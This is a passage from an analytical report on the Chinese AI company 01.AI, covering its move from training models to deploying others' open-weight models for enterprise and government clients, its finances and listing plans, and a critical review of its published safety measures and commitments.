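His argument is more convincing when applied to 01.AI alone. Zhipu raised about $350 million in 2023, more than the $250 million round that 01.AI was trying to close in May 2024. 01.AI had less money, had lost its head of pretraining and had no model that clearly beat the free ones. It was reasonable for 01.AI to stop, but that did not mean every startup should.

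### A map of the client's business

01.AI now fine-tunes models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and installs them on its clients' premises, which suits the many large organisations that want to keep sensitive data in-house. It can do this because the models have open weights, whereas a closed model normally runs only on machines its developer controls or approves. Lee also promotes the arrangement as a way for clients to stay independent, 张 reported, because they can change models without handing their data and know-how to a single supplier.

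On top of the model, 01.AI builds what it calls an ontology. The term comes from Palantir, the American data company that first served intelligence agencies and armies and later expanded into industry. Lee calls 01.AI "the Palantir of China". He told 宋 (2026), in *对话李开复*, that a language model in a company is like a brilliant new graduate who does not know how the place works. The ontology records who reports to whom, which data matter and who makes which decisions. It also defines things such as customers, orders and stock, the links between them and the actions staff may take.

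Suppose a factory manager asks which customers will suffer if a supplier closes for a week. The software can follow the links from the supplier to its parts, from the parts to the orders and from the orders to the customers. The model bases its answer on those records and can suggest moving stock between warehouses. Before any stock moves, the system checks whether the company's rules and the user's permissions allow it. The hard part is recording links that previously existed only in spreadsheets and people's heads. To do this, 01.AI sends engineers to work inside the client's business, another practice it took from Palantir.

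All this is part of a platform called Wance AI. Products built on it include Boss AI for chief executives and separate agents for salespeople and investment managers, according to 智东西. (An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks in several steps.) Lee uses his own version, Kaifu AI, which reads meeting records, identifies key employees and warns which of them may resign. 01.AI said its orders grew fivefold and it converted leads into sales at a much higher rate after adopting the system. But Lee was also flying around the world selling in person, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the software works.

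Local governments are important customers. 01.AI has set up AI industry bases in Neijiang, a city in Sichuan, and in a district of Wuhan. Lee told Song (宋) that the company provides the agent platform, installs it privately and then promotes it to state-owned and private companies nearby. In Neijiang on 25 November 2026 for a conference on 01.AI's business in south-west China, he told Cover News (封面新闻) that a company's top leader must drive its AI transformation. 01.AI has also formed a joint venture with CP Group, a Thai conglomerate, that uses AI on poultry farms.

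01.AI no longer sells public access to its own models. It closed its public model platform to new users and new payments on 10 August 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *零一万物：大模型开放平台将逐步停止面向用户提供在线体验等相关服务* (2026). Model trials and API calls (requests that other companies' software sends to a model) ended on 3 September. Customers had until 3 December to claim refunds.

### Who built AlemLLM?

The company's best-known foreign project is in Kazakhstan, where Lee sits on the national council for AI development. In July 2025 the government unveiled AlemLLM, a Kazakh-language model that it planned to connect to eGov, its public services portal. Astana Hub, a state-backed technology park, released the model to the public in August, according to The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available*.

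On the model's download page, Astana Hub describes AlemLLM as its own customisation and credits 01.AI with "technical support", but doesn't say where the underlying model came from. El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025) reported that the model was created on the "YuAI Lightning platform" during a visit by Lee. That name is almost certainly a garbled reference to Yi-Lightning.

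The technical details fit that explanation reasonably well. AlemLLM is a mixture of experts with 56 layers and 247 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 61 layers and 671 billion parameters, and the Qwen model closest in size has 94 layers and 235 billion parameters, so AlemLLM is not simply a fine-tuned copy of either. However, 01.AI gives Yi-Lightning's size as 100 billion parameters. That may be a loose translation, because Chinese companies often use the word for "hundred billion" for any model between 100 billion and a trillion parameters.

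AlemLLM scores slightly higher than Yi-Lightning in Astana Hub's own tests. It averages 0.826 on six Kazakh tests, compared with Yi-Lightning's 0.812, and its lead is almost the same in Russian and English. It scores lower than Yi-Lightning on two of the Kazakh tests, which measure common-sense reasoning. It also beats GPT-4o's Kazakh average of 0.776. El.kz reported that it outperforms Gemini as well, but Astana Hub's results do not include Gemini.

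AlemLLM was probably adapted from Yi-Lightning or a related unreleased model, though only 01.AI or Astana Hub can confirm this. If so, it fits with 01.AI's departure from pretraining, since customising an existing model for a new language costs far less than building one. It would also mean that a version of 01.AI's last flagship is available under an Apache 2.0 licence. If 01.AI instead trained a new 247-billion-parameter model in 2025, it continued pretraining for longer than the press reported.

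### Orders, revenue and one very busy salesman

Almost all the figures for the new business come from Lee or the company. Lee told 36Kr that about 70% of 2024 revenue came from businesses and most of the rest from consumer tools sold abroad, such as PopAi. By his account, 01.AI took orders worth 500 million yuan in 2025 and had audited revenue of 250 million yuan. That revenue was about two and a half times the 2024 figure, roughly in line with the growth he had promised. The gap between orders and revenue is normal, because an order becomes revenue only as the company delivers the work, but it means orders can be a misleading measure of the company's size.

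The figure for 2026 is harder to interpret because reports describe 1.5 billion yuan both as contracts already signed and as a target. In June 宋 wrote that 01.AI's contracts for the year had already reached that amount, but asked Lee about it as a target in the same interview. 虎嗅 reported that orders had passed 1.5 billion by May, and that the company aimed for 1.5 to 2 billion for the whole year and to break even. In October 赵 (2026), in *零一万物获杭州国资数亿元投资 总部将落地杭州*, again called 1.5 billion a target. If 01.AI had signed that much by May, it had already met its annual target and did not raise it. Some of the total may be preliminary agreements or work spread over several years. Even if all of it is firm, it would produce about 750 million yuan of revenue at the 2025 ratio, and not necessarily within the year.

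Lee brings in much of this work himself. He told Song that he had met more than 100 chief executives in a year, half of them outside China, and that 10% to 15% of such meetings led to a deal. At that rate, 100 meetings would produce 10 to 15 clients, who would have to spend an average of at least 100 million yuan each to reach 1.5 billion yuan. A few very large contracts, perhaps with governments, therefore probably make up much of the total.

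虎嗅 argued that clients buy from 01.AI because they trust Lee, and that they might leave when he does. It also compared 01.AI with SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company that did a lot of custom work for large clients and lost 4.3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 3.8 billion. In January 2025 Lee told 36Kr that 01.AI would avoid one-off projects because they often lose money. By June 2026 he told 宋 that AI had made customisation so fast that it might be necessary for growth. He may be right, since coding tools have improved enormously and a demonstration now takes days, but engineers still have to learn how each client works, and 01.AI still needs clients to pay on time.

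With about 240 employees and no large training runs to fund, 01.AI can break even on far less revenue than its former rivals would need. Stanciuc reported that half of 01.AI's business comes from outside China. Lee has ruled out selling in the United States, where he says buyers are wary of Chinese software.

### Hangzhou now, Hong Kong next

On 28 October 2026, 01.AI signed an agreement with Hangzhou and its Linping district, a manufacturing area. The agreement brought 01.AI money, and the city also promised access to local factories and exporters where the company can install its systems. Lee said that Hangzhou was the only city to produce a complete plan within a month. He also said that a company hoping to list next year needs a city that understands and supports it, 张 reported. Neither side has published the exact sum, the size of the stake or the valuation.

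Lee is aiming for a Hong Kong listing in 2027. In July he said that 01.AI was raising a final private funding round and unwinding its offshore holding structure, a chain of foreign companies that many Chinese startups set up to take dollar investment. He expected the round to close around when 01.AI publishes its first annual results, which should be in early 2027 because its financial year ends in December. The Hangzhou investment may be part of that round, but the company has not confirmed this.

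## What has 01.AI said and done about AI safety?

Most of what 01.AI has published about safety dates from 2024, when it still trained its own models. Its two technical reports describe RAISE, the Responsible AI Safety Engine, the company's name for a series of measures from choosing the training text to checking the finished answer. In December 2024 and February 2025 the company also joined two sets of voluntary commitments, one Chinese and one international. By February, most of its pretraining staff were moving to Alibaba.

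### From the first filter to the last check

RAISE begins with filtering the pretraining data. According to the *Yi* report, some filters removed private information and reduced the amount of sexual, violent and extremist text. A model trained on less of this material is less likely to produce it, although some always gets through the filters.

For fine-tuning, the company drew up a list of harms and collected examples of each. The list covers hate speech, discrimination, violence, self-harm, mental health, drug use, sexual content, illegal activities, unethical conduct, invasions of privacy, cybersecurity, superstition, religious sensitivities and "environmental disharmony", which 01.AI does not explain. It has no entry for models that deceive their users and no separate entry for weapons of mass destruction, though "illegal activities" presumably covers the latter. The company also trained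 the model on prompts that imitate attempts at misuse. It said this made the model more resistant but gave no figures.

By the time of Yi-Lightning, 01.AI was also scoring answers for safety during preference training, so that the model became less likely to give harmful ones. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* describes two more safeguards that ran while people used the model. One screened each incoming message for malicious, discriminatory or hateful content. The other checked the model's answer for bias, accuracy, legality and suitability. The report does not give error rates for either safeguard or specify whether the system blocked bad answers or rewrote them.

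Those last two safeguards protect only people who reach the model through 01.AI's servers. A download contains the parameters but not the screening programs, and whoever runs the model decides whether to install anything similar. The effects of data filtering and fine-tuning do come with the parameters, but anyone can cheaply fine-tune a chat model again to remove its refusals. 01.AI also published a version of Yi-34B from before fine-tuning, which was not trained on the safety examples.

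Yi-Lightning had all four layers, the most safeguards of any Yi model, but 01.AI seems never to have released its weights. It went offline when the company ended public access to its models in September 2026, while the Yi models with the fewest safeguards stayed available.

### "Political propaganda"

According to the *Yi* report, 01.AI also filtered out toxic pages, meaning those with content "such as violence, pornography, and political propaganda". 01.AI does not define "political propaganda". Read literally, the term would cover government slogans as well as dissident writing.

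Chinese law makes a narrower reading more likely. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to subvert the state, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, along with violent and obscene material. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In its review *AI Safety in China*, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. The total had reached 538 by the end of August 2025, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025).

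The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so they did not require 01.AI to filter a model for users elsewhere. A checking program can have different settings in different countries, but the company trained one set of parameters for everybody, so any text it left out of the training data is missing from every copy. Users who know what is missing can restore some of it by training the model further.

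Enforcement has become stricter since then. Merits & Tree, a Chinese law firm, reported in July 2026 that regulators had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign whose targets included unregistered models and weak content filters. The following month 01.AI closed its public model platform to new users. These rules apply much less to a company that sells only private installations, though that may not be why 01.AI closed the platform.

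### What the reports leave out

Neither technical report gives the result of a safety test. For Yi, 01.AI wrote its own set of questions to measure whether the chat models were helpful and harmless, but withheld the scores because its internal tests might be unfair to other companies' models. That concern justifies not publishing a ranking, but it doesn't justify withholding Yi's own score, which readers could have used to judge whether the safety training worked.

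The closest thing to a safety result in the *Yi* report is the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Yi-34B-Chat scored 62.4, ahead of the largest Llama 2 chat model's 54.0. A model can do well on this test and still help someone commit fraud. All the tests in the Yi-Lightning report measure the model's ability or how highly people and other models rate its answers.

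The reports also don't describe tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Neither report sets out conditions under which 01.AI would have withheld a model. These omissions probably mattered little for Yi-34B, because it was far behind GPT-4 at reasoning and programming, and GPT-4 had already been on the market for more than seven months. They are harder to excuse for Yi-Lightning, which 01.AI promoted as one of the best models in the world.

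The Yi-Lightning report lists 3 of its 44 contributors under safety, compared with 3 under evaluation and 14 under pretraining. None of the three safety contributors appears in the *Yi* report's list of 31 authors. That report mentions safety as one of the team's roles but doesn't identify who worked on it. The count is only a rough guide to effort, since people on other teams may also have worked on safety. Together, the two reports devote less than three pages to safety.

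### Two sets of promises

01.AI's first safety commitments were the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The English list of 17 signatories includes "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology", a literal translation of 01.AI's Chinese name. The companies promised to put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, and to have experts try to make each model misbehave before releasing or updating it. They also promised to encrypt operational data, limit who can see it, test their own systems for weaknesses, tell the public what their models cannot do, and study the risks of agents.

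The other set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argued that more Chinese signatories could help build an international consensus. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the same day that the new signatories were 01.AI, MiniMax, Nvidia and the American startup Magic.

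The Seoul signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to decide in advance which severe risks would be intolerable. If they cannot keep a model below those thresholds, they promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted by MLex. They also promise to publish a safety framework explaining how they will do this. The Chinese document contains no promise to stop. Under it, companies should define "realistic safety risk baselines", but it does not specify what should happen when a model fails to meet them. This is a substantial difference, although *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) says the Chinese text closely mirrors the Seoul one.

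There is no sign that 01.AI published the framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks these documents on a page called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The undated page lists twelve companies with a framework and puts 01.AI among six signatories without one. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul or later had fulfilled the commitments. 01.AI could have published a framework since, but by then it no longer trained large models and had less reason to.

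METR's list of six companies without a published framework also includes Mistral of France, Inflection of the United States, Zhipu and MiniMax. But Nvidia and Magic, which joined on the same day as 01.AI, both have one. Publishing a framework is also a fairly low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks and found many of their promises too vague to check. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of each framework would score 54%.

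Compliance with the Chinese commitments is harder to judge. A reader commenting on the article by Elmgren and colleagues said that DeepSeek and other large companies had reported in July 2025 on how they carried out the commitments, but the reader did not mention 01.AI.

### What Lee thinks

Lee's own opinions are much easier to find than company policy, and they don't necessarily reflect it. In December 2024 he endorsed the research group Epoch AI's estimate that AGI might arrive around 2030, calling it "quite reliable". *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024) reports that he expected AI to be able to do more than people eventually, but perhaps not everything that people can do. In that answer, he did not discuss what might go wrong.

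In the same conversation, Lee said 01.AI had a rule that its researchers should not attempt overly ambitious AGI experiments and should look for practical innovations instead. His reasons were commercial rather than safety-related, as he wanted models that were fast and cheap.

Lee took a similar view of open weights. According to Sun, he said that data which is legal in one country may be illegal in another, that most companies lack the skill to fine-tune a free model, and that many such models are slow and expensive to run. Lee, who was selling model services himself, estimated that in almost 95% of cases a business would do better to hire a model company than to adapt an open model on its own. None of these objections concerns misuse, the usual safety argument against publishing weights.

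By November 2026 Lee was defending Chinese open-weight models to an American audience. *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he credited competition for the models and called it a myth that the government had organised the effort. Lee said that Chinese companies wanted profit more than they wanted to reach AGI first, and that they "are venture funded just like the American companies". The article also reported that investors with government ties had taken part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. Lee's own company had signed its agreement with state investors in Hangzhou about two weeks earlier. His comparison with American venture capital is too simple, although state money does not prove that Beijing directs a company's research.

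In that interview, Lee said the best Chinese models were six to 12 months behind the leading American ones. In October 2024, he had said five months. If both estimates are right, the gap has grown, which fits his view that the United States is well ahead on breakthroughs.

Lee's remarks about risk in 2026 mostly concern who is responsible when software acts on its own. At an AMD developer event in June, he said that AI had crossed the threshold of "autonomous execution". People would give a group of agents a goal, and the agents would plan, act and correct one another. He proposed that one named person, whom he called the directly responsible individual, should make the key decisions and answer for the result, according to 周 (2026), in *李开复对话苏姿丰*. In September he told an investment fair that agents can spot risks and organise evidence for managers, but that people must make the final judgement.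 "AI has no way to bear responsibility," he said, according to IT之家 (2026), in *李开复：AI 没有办法承担责任*.

This is a sensible principle for a business, and it would rule out blaming the software when something goes wrong. But it leaves open how a manager should supervise agents that work faster than anyone can read, and it does not help much with accidents too large for any individual to make up for.

### Who is responsible for a borrowed model?

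The Seoul commitments may no longer apply to 01.AI. The text published by the UK government defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Lee estimates that the Chinese models 01.AI adapts are at least six months behind those. 01.AI also has no say in what goes into their pretraining. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu know far more about how they built their models, and they can test each one once for all its users. A company as small as 01.AI would struggle to repeat that testing, and its results would probably add little.

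That argument depends on the suppliers doing the tests, and their public promises are limited. Zhipu is the only one of the three on the Seoul list, and METR found no framework from it. All three signed the Chinese commitments. The definition of frontier AI is also a problem if the best models keep improving. A model six months behind the leaders in 2026 falls outside the definition, despite being far more capable than anything the companies had in mind in May 2024.

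The commitments mention deploying systems as well as developing models, and 01.AI still makes important choices about deployment. Fine-tuning a model on a client's documents can weaken the refusals that the original developer trained into it, even when nobody intends this. Once the model is installed on the client's premises, any checks that the developer runs on its own servers no longer apply, and 01.AI is the last company involved with the expertise to replace them. Its published account of RAISE covers only the models it trained itself.

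The bigger risks in this business probably have little to do with how powerful the model is. Kaifu AI's warnings about employees who may resign are an example. Suppose a company of 1,000 people installs such a tool, and 100 of them leave in a typical year. If the tool correctly flags 80 of those and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 900, it will produce 170 names, including 90 people who had no plans to leave. A manager who believes the warnings may pass those 90 over for promotion. Some will then leave, which will make the tool appear to have been right about them.

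At the AMD event, Lee described a similar loop in hiring and presented it as an advantage. One agent tracks how new employees perform, and another uses the results to adjust how it screens applicants. If managers underrate a certain kind of employee, the second agent will learn to reject similar applicants, and the company will never find out how they would have done.

China's Personal Information Protection Law already covers part of this. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and they can refuse a decision made by software alone. The duty falls mainly on the employer because it decides how to use the data, but 01.AI designs what managers see. It can show them the evidence behind a warning and how often such warnings are wrong. If it shows only a name, the human judgement Lee insists on means little, because managers have nothing else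 to base it on.

A company like this therefore needs commitments about deployment more than thresholds for frontier models. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which American companies signed, had already recognised that responsibilities differ with a company's role in developing and using AI. 01.AI has accepted much of what a deployer should promise, since the Chinese commitments cover access to clients' data, tests before each update and the risks of agents.

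In his sales pitch at the AMD event, however, Lee advised chief executives not to listen only to their chief information officers, who care about keeping systems stable and secure and may hold back deeper change. He has a point that IT departments tend to choose safe projects of little value, such as meeting summaries. But they also usually control access to data and test new software before it goes live. If a client bypasses them, 01.AI has to do that work itself or make sure someone else does.
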